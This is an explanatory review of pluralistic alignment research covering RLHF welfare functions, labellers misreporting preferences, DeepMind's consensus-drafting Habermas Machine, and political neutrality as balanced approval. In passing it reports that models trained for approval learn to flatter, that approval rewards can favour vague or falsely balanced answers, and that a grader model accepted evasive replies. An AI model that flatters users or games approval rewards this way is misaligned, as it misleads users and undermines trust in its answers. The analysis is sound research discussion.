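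If 80% of labels favour a blunt answer, this model gives the blunt answer 80% of the time. The theorem assumes a model that chooses with exactly the probabilities implied by the fitted rewards. Policy training with a weak KL penalty exaggerates those probabilities, which is why the gentle answer nearly disappears in the case described in the first section. The theorem also assumes that training and use involve the same mix of questions.

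Following a randomly chosen labeller, a rule called *random dictatorship*, gives minorities some influence but ignores how much anyone cares. In the college admissions example, it would leave out the grant four times in five and give an average utility of 0.47, whereas always including the grant would give 0.60. In the worst case, the rule delivers almost none of the welfare that the best policy could. On real preferences from Community Alignment, it lost 26% of the best achievable average welfare. The loss ranged from 16% for choices about who should receive a kidney to 42% for *trolley problems*, in which people choose whom a vehicle should spare.

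### Does it pay to claim to be badly served?

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF is strategyproof in the extreme case where labellers always choose the response they prefer. Each person's vote can then only move the model towards the answer they voted for, so misreporting can't help them.

Real labellers are less consistent, so they have an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose someone slightly prefers blunt answers and chooses them 80% of the time when judging honestly. If they supply a tenth of the labels and start choosing blunt answers every time, the chatbot gives blunt answers two percentage points more often. In this model, a labeller can always gain more by exaggerating further.

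Maximin training rewards a different kind of lie. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two labellers and two responses:

| | First labeller, true utility | First labeller, claimed utility | Second labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response *a* | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Response *b* | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, the maximin rule selects *a*, where the lowest utility is 0.50. If the first labeller falsely claims that *a* is worthless to them, the lowest reported utility becomes 0 for *a* and 0.375 for *b*, so the rule selects *b*. The lie raises the first labeller's utility by 0.25 and lowers the second's by 0.125.

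A group can also gain under a floor by claiming to be badly served. With a floor of 0.4 and honest reports, the minority gets exactly 0.4. Suppose the minority claims that C is worth only 0.3 to it, when the true value is 0.45. The best policy that appears to meet the floor then chooses C two-thirds of the time and B one-third. The minority's true utility rises to 0.5, while the majority's falls from 0.87 to 0.77. Under the "no worse than random" floor, the same lie would raise the minority's utility from 0.38 to 0.47. If every group understated its utilities this way, soon no policy would appear to meet all the floors.

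Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* labellers, any method that completely prevents such lies (a "strategyproof" method) can in the worst case deliver as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must let one fixed voter decide, consider only two fixed options, or choose at random between rules of these kinds. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and share a second choice worth almost 1 to everyone. Letting one person decide produces a total welfare of 1, but the shared second choice would produce nearly 10.

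Their remedy leaves labellers a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each labeller values each feature, takes the median across labellers, and chooses a policy that does well even if those estimates are somewhat wrong. If three people give warmth weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 even if the third person claims a weight of 100. The possible gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller, so four times as many comparisons halve it. This requires that a policy can vary each feature independently, which is often untrue of text. For example, a longer answer usually contains more detail.

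The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how strongly people feel, but for the same reason it protects minorities poorly. The chatbot gives A when 80% of labellers share the same tastes, because every median is then the majority's value. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that their method approaches the best average policy as the number of labellers grows, but their proof requires the median to approach the mean, which doesn't happen in a population that splits 80 to 20.

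A developer who wants to guarantee a minimum for every person or group has to decide how much to trust complaints. Minimums for large groups are harder for one person to manipulate than minimums for individuals. Checking complaints against other evidence, such as whether an answer solved the user's problem, would make lying harder still.

### Should the minimum concern preferences at all?

All these floors are based on how well a model satisfies people's preferences. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that the minimum should instead consist of objective standards. They want developers to train a model for competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to have it refuse when no answer meets all these limits. Like harm-bounded alignment, this approach pursues a goal under constraints, but it constrains the answers instead of what each person receives.

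Kazeev and Phan mainly argue that people's ratings often reward the wrong things. People say they want accurate information, yet they tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models trained for approval learn to flatter. Some common preferences are also harmful. Kazeev and Phan cite an estimate by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, that about 30% of adults believe raising a child properly requires physical punishment. A guaranteed minimum level of satisfaction would protect these adults as much as anyone else, and would give them extra weight if the model kept disappointing them.

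Kazeev and Phan still want models to adapt to people in many ways. A model should follow local conventions and assume a user's own legal system when they ask about a contract. It should also respect differences over questions such as how to weigh individual freedom against duty to family, where they think no external standard makes one side right. But they would not let a model be dishonest to get better results. For example, they would forbid it to exaggerate a treatment's benefits, even if that persuaded a patient to keep taking it.

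Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also reject preferences as the target, but for a different reason. Annotators comparing two answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which would make their own lives better, so their choices are evidence about a standard for good assistance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate the standards for its role. Kazeev and Phan object that people with harmful values might negotiate harmful standards.

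This criticism weakens the meaning of "welfare" in the Community Alignment test. If an annotator's choices reflect a view about which answers are good in general, negative welfare means that the model often contradicts their judgement, not necessarily that it has harmed them.

The best reply is that objective standards leave most of the problem unsolved. A, B and C could all be accurate, honest, competent and lawful, so the standards would permit a chatbot that always gives A, even though A is nearly worthless to a fifth of the population. Those people would still need a guaranteed minimum based on what they find useful.

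The four standards also don't clearly exclude everything that Kazeev and Phan want to exclude. Kazeev and Phan hold that questions about gender roles have no external standard and that any answer has to come from combining people's opinions. Their test treats a view as a legitimate difference if no external standard refutes it and a model can express it without violating the four standards. Some views that disadvantage women would pass, and a model that adapted to local opinion could then adopt them. Lawfulness gives limited protection, because a government can apply an unjust law predictably and to everyone. Kazeev and Phan also concede that their choice of standards comes from a particular tradition and that people will dispute the boundaries.

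Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more open to unequal weights and guarantees. Because they treat preferences as evidence, they allow a developer to give more weight to the people an answer could harm, partly because those people often know more about the harm. They would consider letting the person with the strongest objection decide when disagreement is serious. They also suggest vetoes for people with a particular claim, such as copyright holders whose work a model might copy.

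A developer can combine the two kinds of minimum by discarding answers that break the objective standards and then setting floors on utility among the rest. Discarding answers can lower the floor the developer can guarantee. If B contained a falsehood that the minority liked, only A and C would remain, and the highest floor both groups could share would fall from 0.6 to 0.45.

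## Consensus statements written to win everyone's approval

The rules in the previous sections choose among existing responses, but a language model can also write a new one. If the chatbot wrote a fourth response worth 0.9 to the majority and 0.7 to the minority, that response would beat A, B and C on the average, the product and the minimum, so all three rules would select it.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that takes a small group's written opinions on a political question and drafts a statement that everyone in the group might accept.

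### From opinions to a statement

The researchers, most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote 152 questions about British public policy, such as whether to lower speed limits. They used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to generate more, and kept 2,922 after removing questions likely to attract extremist or discriminatory answers. The study involved 3,211 people in Britain, in 746 groups of four or five. For each question, the finished system works as follows:

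1. Each person has five minutes to write a paragraph giving their opinion.
2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla receives the question and all the opinions, and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model receives the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and predicts how strongly that person would agree. With five people and 16 candidates, this makes 80 predictions.
4. A welfare function combines the predictions for each candidate, and the group sees the candidate with the highest score.

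Participants gave earlier statements two ratings from 1 to 7, one for agreement and one for quality of writing. The researchers fine-tuned Chinchilla on the statements rated highly for quality. They trained the reward model on 10,434 pairs of statements that the same person had rated more than one point apart for agreement, so that it learned to predict which statement someone with a given opinion would prefer.

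The written opinion replaces the group labels and records of past choices that other methods need, so the reward model can make predictions for new people, and nobody has to decide in advance which groups exist.

The welfare function comes from the power-mean family, which ranges from the average to the minimum. It is used only to choose among finished candidate statements, so a developer can change it without retraining. The main experiments used the average.

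### How much agreement the statements won

Bakker and colleagues compared the full system with Chinchilla given only a prompt. In one test with 224 participants, the full system's statements had the higher average agreement in 82% of comparisons, and in 80% when the prompt included three worked examples. A fairer baseline is the fine-tuned model writing a single statement, without the reward model and welfare function. The full system also beat this baseline, but by much less. In a regression on the agreement ratings, fine-tuning had about three times the effect of selecting among candidates, although the two effects were closer on unfamiliar topics.

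Participants also rated the opinions of the other people in their group. The system's best statement beat the best of these opinions 65% of the time, and 59.5% of the time on unfamiliar topics. This is a fairly easy test, because people wrote the opinions to express their own views, not to find a compromise.

A harder test is whether a statement can satisfy everyone. The table covers only the rounds in which group members began on different sides, about half of the total:

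| Method | Rounds with a statement acceptable to all | Statements less divisive than the original proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 40.8% | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuned model, no selection | 31.9% | 58.8% |
| Prompt with examples | 31.6% | 53.1% |
| Prompt without examples | 33.8% | 54.6% |

On the first measure, fine-tuning alone did no better than prompting, so the gain came from selection. Predicting each person's reaction therefore seems to matter more for winning over the last dissenter than for raising average agreement. The figures are somewhat inflated because each method had two statements per round and needed only one to succeed. The formula also excludes neutral ratings, so "acceptable to all" may include statements that someone neither supported nor opposed. Even so, the full system failed to satisfy everyone in 59% of the divided rounds.

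A statement could also win approval by being generally sensible, without reflecting what the group wrote. To check this, the researchers left one or two of the five opinions out of the input without telling anyone. People whose opinions were left out agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, so the statements did depend on the opinions supplied. Quality ratings did not differ reliably between the people whose opinions were included and those whose opinions were left out.

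In one published example, chosen at random from the divided rounds, five people discussed whether the government should subsidise house prices. The system's statement endorsed subsidies and then repeated one participant's paragraph almost word for word, including a remark about handouts to "the idle". It contained nothing from the participant who opposed subsidies.

### Why the choice of welfare function made no difference

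In a separate experiment, Bakker and colleagues selected statements by the average, the product or the minimum of the predicted agreement. No rule reliably produced the highest score on the measure it was meant to maximize. The only clear difference was the opposite of what was expected, as the most dissatisfied person liked the statements chosen by the average better than those chosen by the minimum.

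A published example about banning smoking in the home suggests one reason. Participant 3 supported a ban and the other three opposed it. Their agreement ratings were:

| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system: ban it in public places, not at home | 5 | 7 | 3 | 7 | **5.5** | **3** |
| Fine-tuned model: ban it at home if children are present | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 2 |
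| Prompt with examples: ban it at home | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 |

The first statement scores highest on both the average and the minimum, although the ban's supporter still somewhat disagrees with it. Bakker and colleagues similarly suggest that choosing statements for their average already raises the strongest dissenter's agreement. Prediction errors may also contribute to the lack of a measurable difference, because the minimum depends on the prediction for a single person, whereas errors about five people partly cancel in an average. The experiment found no measurable difference between welfare functions with these candidates and this reward model, which doesn't show that the functions are interchangeable in general.

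### The Habermas Machine

DeepMind's next version replaced the welfare function with an election. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain.

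A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters again predicts how each person would respond to 16 candidates, but the system keeps only each person's predicted ranking. It then combines these rankings with the *Schulze method*, a voting rule that compares every pair of candidates by how many people prefer each. A candidate that beats every other candidate wins. If the results form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its weakest victory.

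Like instant-runoff voting, the Schulze method keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. Suppose three people in a group of five each have a different favourite among three almost identical statements, and the other two prefer a rival. Counting first places would elect the rival, with two votes to one for each of the similar statements. Under the Schulze method, each of the three similar statements beats the rival by three votes to two, so one of them wins.

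*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. A welfare function has to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and it may reward exaggeration. But voting, like Freedman's juries, doesn't protect a small minority. In a group with four majority members and one minority member, the Schulze method would choose response A.

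The procedure gives outvoted participants a second chance to influence the result. Participants rank the machine's initial statements and see the winner. Each person then writes a private critique, and the machine uses the critiques to draft and select revised statements. When people chose between the original winner and the revised one, they preferred the revision 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they favoured it only because it came later and they had put more effort into it, the researchers ran a further experiment in which the machine wrote some second-round statements without access to the critiques. People still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

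### Comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and asked one member of each to act as mediator. The mediators received instructions and a bonus for every statement their group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but people still agreed more with the machine's when the analysis controlled for length.

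Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The summary of the 2024 paper also lists "perceived fairness" among the advantages. But the raters' scores did not differ significantly on whether statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The raters thought the human-written statements more often expressed the writer's own opinion, which may be what the summary means by fairness.

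The mediators were not professionals, and this test had no critique round, so it is weak evidence of how the full procedure would compare with an experienced mediator. The machine's clearer advantage is speed, since it took seconds rather than the minutes people needed.

### Less division, and what happened to minorities

Participants reported whether they agreed with a proposal on each question before and after the discussions. *Group agreement* was the gap between the percentages on the two sides, so a split of 80% to 20% scored 60 points. Group agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous increased from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions showed no change.

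Mediation therefore seems to do more than expose people to other views, but the mediator may not need to be a machine. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong based on the study's supplementary material, reports that human mediators increased group agreement about as much as the machine did.

To see how much influence minorities had on the text, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a line between "yes" and "no". If the majority's opinions were at 1 and the minority's at 0, a statement at 0.7 would give the minority a weight of 0.3. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The model's placements are only approximate, since its placements of people's written opinions had a correlation of 0.64 with the positions those people stated.

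People's views shifted towards the majority overall, even though the text moved towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that groups moved further when more of the statements leaned towards the majority, so mere exposure to such statements probably doesn't explain the shift. The minority's average weight of 0.36 measures only its influence on the wording, and doesn't guarantee that any particular dissenter can accept the statement.

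The team repeated the experiment with 200 people selected to represent the British population, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. Group agreement rose again. On five questions there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison increased from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change.

### Is agreement the right goal?

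In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández objects that the Habermas Machine overemphasises agreement and reduces people to producing and rating opinions in private. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a related argument by Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not make consensus the purpose of deliberation.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can record a disagreement that everyone recognises, and that people may endorse it because they think the process is fair. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a different prompt could make the machine highlight dissent. This would change the drafts, but the reward model would still give the highest score to whichever draft people were most likely to agree with. A developer who wanted clear accounts of disagreement would probably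 have to train the reward model on different ratings.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that the private format gives people little chance to build trust or empathy, because they never talk to each other, although they may be more candid. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of it.

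Neither system checks facts, so a group of misinformed people can get an inaccurate statement that they all like. Kazeev and Phan see this danger in training for approval generally.

### Larger groups and public use

The experiments used groups of about five. With a thousand people, a system that maximises approval might produce short, bland statements that offend nobody, and people would struggle to check whether a statement reflected what everyone wrote. The 2026 paper suggests dividing a thousand people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and combining the tables' statements ten at a time. People could inspect the result at each level. But a minority that made up 20% of every table could lose at all of them, and later rounds would start from statements that left out its view.

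Prediction errors also matter more, because people can't read and rank many candidate statements themselves. The reward model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views, which would make their simulated votes less reliable. Tessler and colleagues propose showing people the predictions and letting them make corrections. They also warn that the system assumes people give honest opinions, and that people who use it repeatedly may learn to manipulate it.

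Public bodies already use related tools. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Polis, which maps clusters of agreement among large numbers of people, and Engaged California, a state programme that first addressed rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* reports that Washington, D.C., used a Stanford platform at a public meeting about AI in government. The 2026 paper leaves open who should run a system like the Habermas Machine and whether people would take part in good faith when the outcome had real political consequences.

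Participants' time is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but the outcome would depend even more on predictions of what people think.

### From group statements to an assistant's answers

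The same demand on people's time makes the method hard to use for an ordinary chatbot. The reward model needs each person's opinion on the question at hand, and a chatbot can't collect a paragraph from everyone affected before it answers. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* describes a way to reuse one conversation for many later judgements. A language model helps a person criticise examples of an AI agent's behaviour and work out what they prefer, and a second language model uses the transcript to score new behaviour. In studies with 30 participants, this improved accuracy by 9% to 12% over a version without the reflection. This approach produces a separate reward for each person, so a developer who wants one policy for everyone still has to choose a welfare function.

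The goal is also different. Participants judged whether they agreed with a statement about public policy, but someone who asks an assistant for help with a tax form needs a correct answer, whether or not a group of four people would agree with it. Consensus training is better suited to contested questions, for which a developer could replace the small group with raters from opposing political sides.

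## Political answers that both sides approve

People who disagree about gun control can agree on what makes a good answer to a question about it. Someone who opposes new gun laws may approve of an answer that presents the case for them, provided it also presents the case against them fairly. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, based a definition of political neutrality on this idea and tested it with 7,434 Americans. The researchers measured approval of existing answers and did not train a model, so the results only suggest what a training method could aim for.

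### Maximum equal approval

Suppose two groups take opposite sides on an issue, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their average approval ratings for a response, on a scale from 0 to 1. Stray and colleagues first discard every response not on the Pareto frontier. From the rest they choose the one with the smallest imbalance, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, and call it the *maximum equal approval* response. In the chatbot example, A, B and C have imbalances of 0.9, 0 and 0.4, so B is the maximum equal approval response.

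Maximin also picks B. If a response on the frontier scores 0.6 with both sides, any response with different scores must score below 0.6 with at least one side, because otherwise the first response would not be on the frontier. The two rules therefore agree whenever some response on the frontier pleases both sides equally. Stray and colleagues expect such a response to exist, since small changes of wording can shift approval slightly towards either side.

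A developer who tests only a few responses may not find one that is best under both rules, and the rules can then disagree. Suppose response A scores 0.50 with the first side and 0.55 with the second, while response B scores 0.90 and 0.52. A has the smaller imbalance, but maximin would choose B because its lower score is higher. B seems the better choice, since it raises the first side's approval by 0.40 and lowers the second's by only 0.03. In the study's data, the choice of rule made little difference.

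Stray and colleagues argue that answers should get equal approval from both sides, because they think the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides' trust, as a mediator must. Their rule ignores group size, so it has the same drawback as maximin when one group is small.

One side may also use the rating scale more harshly than the other. Suppose each of the best answers is worth a total of 1.2 to the two sides, so equal treatment gives each side 0.6. If the second side distrusts AI and rates every answer 0.1 lower than it otherwise would, the rule will choose an answer worth 0.55 to the first side and 0.65 to the second. Partisans could also lower their ratings on purpose to get this result.

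### What people approved of

The researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, deportation and the minimum wage. For each issue, they sorted people into two sides by their answers to a standard survey question. They also collected ten questions per issue, nearly all from Reddit, ranging from neutral to heavily slanted toward either side. One example is "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

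Each of these 200 prompts received eight answers of up to about 150 words, making 1,600 answers in total. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a *balanced* answer, which gave each side one short paragraph and ended by describing the trade-offs without choosing a side.

Participants stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The main measure was agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", where "strongly disagree" counts as 0, a neutral rating as 0.5 and "strongly agree" as 1. The table gives averages over the 20 issues:

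| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it was the equal-approval choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
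| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | **60%** |

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Stray and colleagues call this high approval, although 0.60 is closer to neutral than to "agree", which counts as 0.75. Each score is also an average over the ten prompts for an issue. The definition requires finding the equal-approval answer to a particular question, but a single answer received only about 19 ratings, which is too few to do that.

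Each side's approval was, on average, less than 10% lower for the balanced answer than for an answer on its own side, but conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. The researchers attribute these larger drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. When participants judged whether an answer was fair, the average drop was 2% or less, so some people apparently found the balanced answer fair but still liked it less.

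The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama were more popular with liberals than with conservatives, and GPT's had the widest gap. Yet most defaults were more popular with conservatives on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. Grok's average gap was close to zero, but its answers reached the frontier on only one issue in 20. They also leaned towards liberals on some issues, such as abortion, and towards conservatives on others, such as deportation. A model can therefore have a small average gap even when its answers get low approval and favour different sides on different issues.

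Slanted prompts lowered approval, especially of default answers. But participants were judging answers to other people's questions, and someone who asks a slanted question hoping for support might like a balanced answer even less.

The balanced answers came from prompting alone. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which a small change to the prompt also made many models more neutral and increased users' trust. A developer who wants to train for approval should therefore compare the trained model with a well-prompted one. Training could still do better, because it can find formats that the writer of a prompt didn't specify.

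### From ratings to a reward

The simplest reward for an answer is its approval rate in the group that approves of it least. Training a model to maximize this reward applies maximin to approval. Researchers call the general approach *bridging*, because it favours content that appeals to people on both sides of a divide.

In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used the score to select statements during a conflict. More than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part between April and July 2024. They wrote statements and voted on some of one another's, and an algorithm estimated the missing votes. A language model then rewrote the statements that had broad support, and participants voted on the results. At least 84% of each side agreed with every final statement. People who already work for peace are easier to unite than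 the general public. The team also calls the project a case study, not research.

Konya and colleagues worried that the minimum is fragile when there are many groups, because one wrong estimate for a small group can eliminate a good statement. They therefore also used the formula behind *Community Notes*, a feature of the social network X. Users write notes that add context to posts, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The algorithm learns to predict user *u*'s rating of note *n*:

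rating ≈ μ + *i_u* + *i_n* + *f_u* × *f_n*

Here μ is the general level of ratings and *i_u* is how generously the user rates. The number *f_u* places the user on the main line of disagreement, which the algorithm finds in the ratings without group labels, and *f_n* is the note's slant along that line. The remaining term, *i_n*, is the part of a note's appeal that doesn't depend on which side someone is on, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

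Suppose the two sides are at +1 and −1, and ignore μ and *i_u*. If one side rates a note 0.9 and the other rates it 0.1, the note's slant is 0.4 and its helpfulness score is 0.5. A note that both sides rate 0.7 has no slant and scores 0.7. The user term *i_u* also corrects for a side that rates everything harshly, which the plain minimum does not do.

But the helpfulness score in this example is the midpoint between the two sides, not the minimum. In the chatbot example, A would score 0.55, B 0.60 and C 0.65, so C would win. The result also depends on where the algorithm puts zero on the line of disagreement. If the majority makes up 80% of the population and zero falls at the average user, the score becomes the ordinary average over people and A wins. The fitting procedure penalises large values, which can move the zero point towards the larger side. A reward based on Community Notes may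 therefore protect a small minority less than the system's reputation for bridging suggests.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this score to train language models that write notes. A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a draft and calculate the expected *i_n* from those predictions. The language model would learn to write notes with high scores, while people would still decide which notes X shows. Li and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from community feedback, and it resembles the consensus systems in the previous section, except that the raters are a large group of the public and the reward changes the model itself.

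*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a reward that researchers have used in training. For each topic, a language model writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. A second model places each new response between them on a scale from 1 to 5. Helpful responses get a higher reward the closer they are to 3, and unhelpful ones get none, which removes the incentive to dodge the question. The reward does not require any member of the public to approve of the response. The midpoint depends on the two reference answers, so making one of them more extreme would move the target towards its side.

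Rewarding balanced text may change a model's answers more than its underlying tendencies. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared a model before and after alignment training on 84 prompts, using a partisan scale based on its internal activity. Scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.25 before training. Afterwards they fell in a narrow band around 0.17, and the model began to list several perspectives. The paper's title calls the alignment shallow and the partisan structure intact. But the researchers derived the scale from the trained model and warn that the earlier scores have no clear partisan meaning, so the comparison can't show how much partisanship training removed.

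### Does approval reward vagueness?

A vague answer gives people less to object to. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only for a high bridging score would settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether ambiguous statements do in fact attract broader support. They define a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it permits. A language model invents cases to which the statement might apply, and simulated people judge each one. If a share *x* of their verdicts is "permitted", the ambiguity for that case is

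4 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

This is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.64 when the verdicts split 80 to 20, and 1 when they split evenly. The statement's score is the average over all cases.

Dong and colleagues applied the measure to four public discussions on Polis, where participants vote on one another's statements. One was about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three were about climate policy in Austria. A statement's bridging score was the lower of its agreement rates in the two main opinion groups. They had expected ambiguous statements to score higher, but found no significant link between ambiguity and bridging score in any of the four discussions. They suggest that a vague proposal may reassure neither side about what would happen in practice.

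In an analysis of statements from the Habermas Machine experiments, fewer people strongly agreed as ambiguity rose and more slightly agreed or were neutral, while the share who disagreed changed little. A reward that counts only the share of people who agree would miss most of this weakening of support, so developers who want to discourage vagueness have a reason to use graded ratings.

The evidence is limited. In a test on 20 university speech policies, the simulated judgements correlated at only 0.48 with real people's, and the analysis did not control for statement length. More importantly, people wrote the Polis statements to express their views, but a model rewarded thousands of times for approval might find kinds of vagueness that people seldom write.

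Automated judges may be easier to satisfy with vague text. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes rated pairs of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request.

### False balance and unpopular truths

Some participants in Stray and colleagues' study objected to balance itself. One wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Such complaints were rare. Participants gave very low ratings to 4% of the balanced answers they read, and a language model found a complaint about false balance in 10% of the comments on those answers, or about 15 comments out of roughly 3,700.

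The low number of complaints does not prove that the balance was appropriate, because raters may not notice when an answer gives a weak argument too much credit. The study also left out the hardest cases, which are questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Its questions were about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions.

On a factual question, rewarding equal approval can favour an evasive answer over a true one. Suppose an accurate answer scores 0.80 with one side and 0.40 with the other, while an answer that falsely calls the evidence mixed scores 0.60 and 0.55. The false answer gets the higher reward under the equal-approval rule because its two scores are closer together. It also gets the higher reward under a rule based on the minimum, because its lower score is 0.55 rather than 0.40.

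Stray and colleagues expect that seeking approval from both sides will encourage accuracy, because each side will mark down misleading arguments from the other. They cite research in which political motives improved crowd-sourced fact-checking, but leave the question to future tests. In the example, however, the false answer wins even though the first side has already marked it down by 0.20. Li and colleagues also warn that models trained for helpfulness scores may learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes with convincing sources. They suggest that AI tools could help raters check claims, for instance by having one model criticise a note while another defends it.

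Stray and colleagues add that most real controversies mix facts with values, including disagreements about which sources to trust. This is a good reason to present more than one perspective on what to do about climate change, but not on whether it is happening. A developer could first discard inaccurate answers, as Kazeev and Phan would, and use both sides' approval only to choose among the rest, but the two sides would probably disagree about which answers to discard.

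### Who counts as a side?

For each issue, the study divided people into two sides by their answer to a single survey question. This is better than sorting everyone into liberals and conservatives, since most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. But two sides can still hide a third position. The abortion question, for example, groups people who want abortion to be legal in all cases with people who want it to be legal in most.

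Stray and colleagues suggest identifying the sides from data. A developer would choose a number of sides *k* and use a clustering method that guarantees representation to any like-minded group making up at least 1/*k* of the population. This method includes a view because enough people hold it, whatever its merits. When *k* is small, the guarantee covers only large groups. A minority of 20% is guaranteed representation only if there are at least five sides, and a 150-word answer has little room for five perspectives. A larger *k* also lets in views that many people would call fringe.

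Equal treatment may also preserve an unequal status quo when one side has more power. Stray and colleagues reply that the less powerful side is often a minority, and that equal approval gives a minority more influence than its numbers would. They also think openly favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people dispute which side is more powerful. They accept that unequal weights may sometimes be justified, and that some positions, such as incitement to violence, should not be represented. Approval ratings can't determine when to make these exceptions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that no definition of neutrality is widely accepted and that many critics consider true neutrality impossible.

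### What developers train for

Developers have commercial and legal reasons to care about political neutrality. Since July 2025, for example, the White House has required AI from government contractors to be "ideologically neutral".

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states that Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms, describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic encourages this with instructions that Claude receives at the start of every conversation in Anthropic's app, and with *character training*, which uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that come closer to a list of written traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal".

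Anthropic rewards political even-handedness, but the reward measures how well a response fits the company's own description of fairness, not whether both conservatives and liberals approve of the response. Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits.

Claude's *constitution*, a long document that sets out Anthropic's intentions for the model, includes the principle that Claude should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Anthropic says the constitution plays a crucial role in training. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. If Anthropic trains a reward model on those rankings, the constitution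 also influences a reward, but the rankings come from a model applying the document rather than from people on opposing sides.

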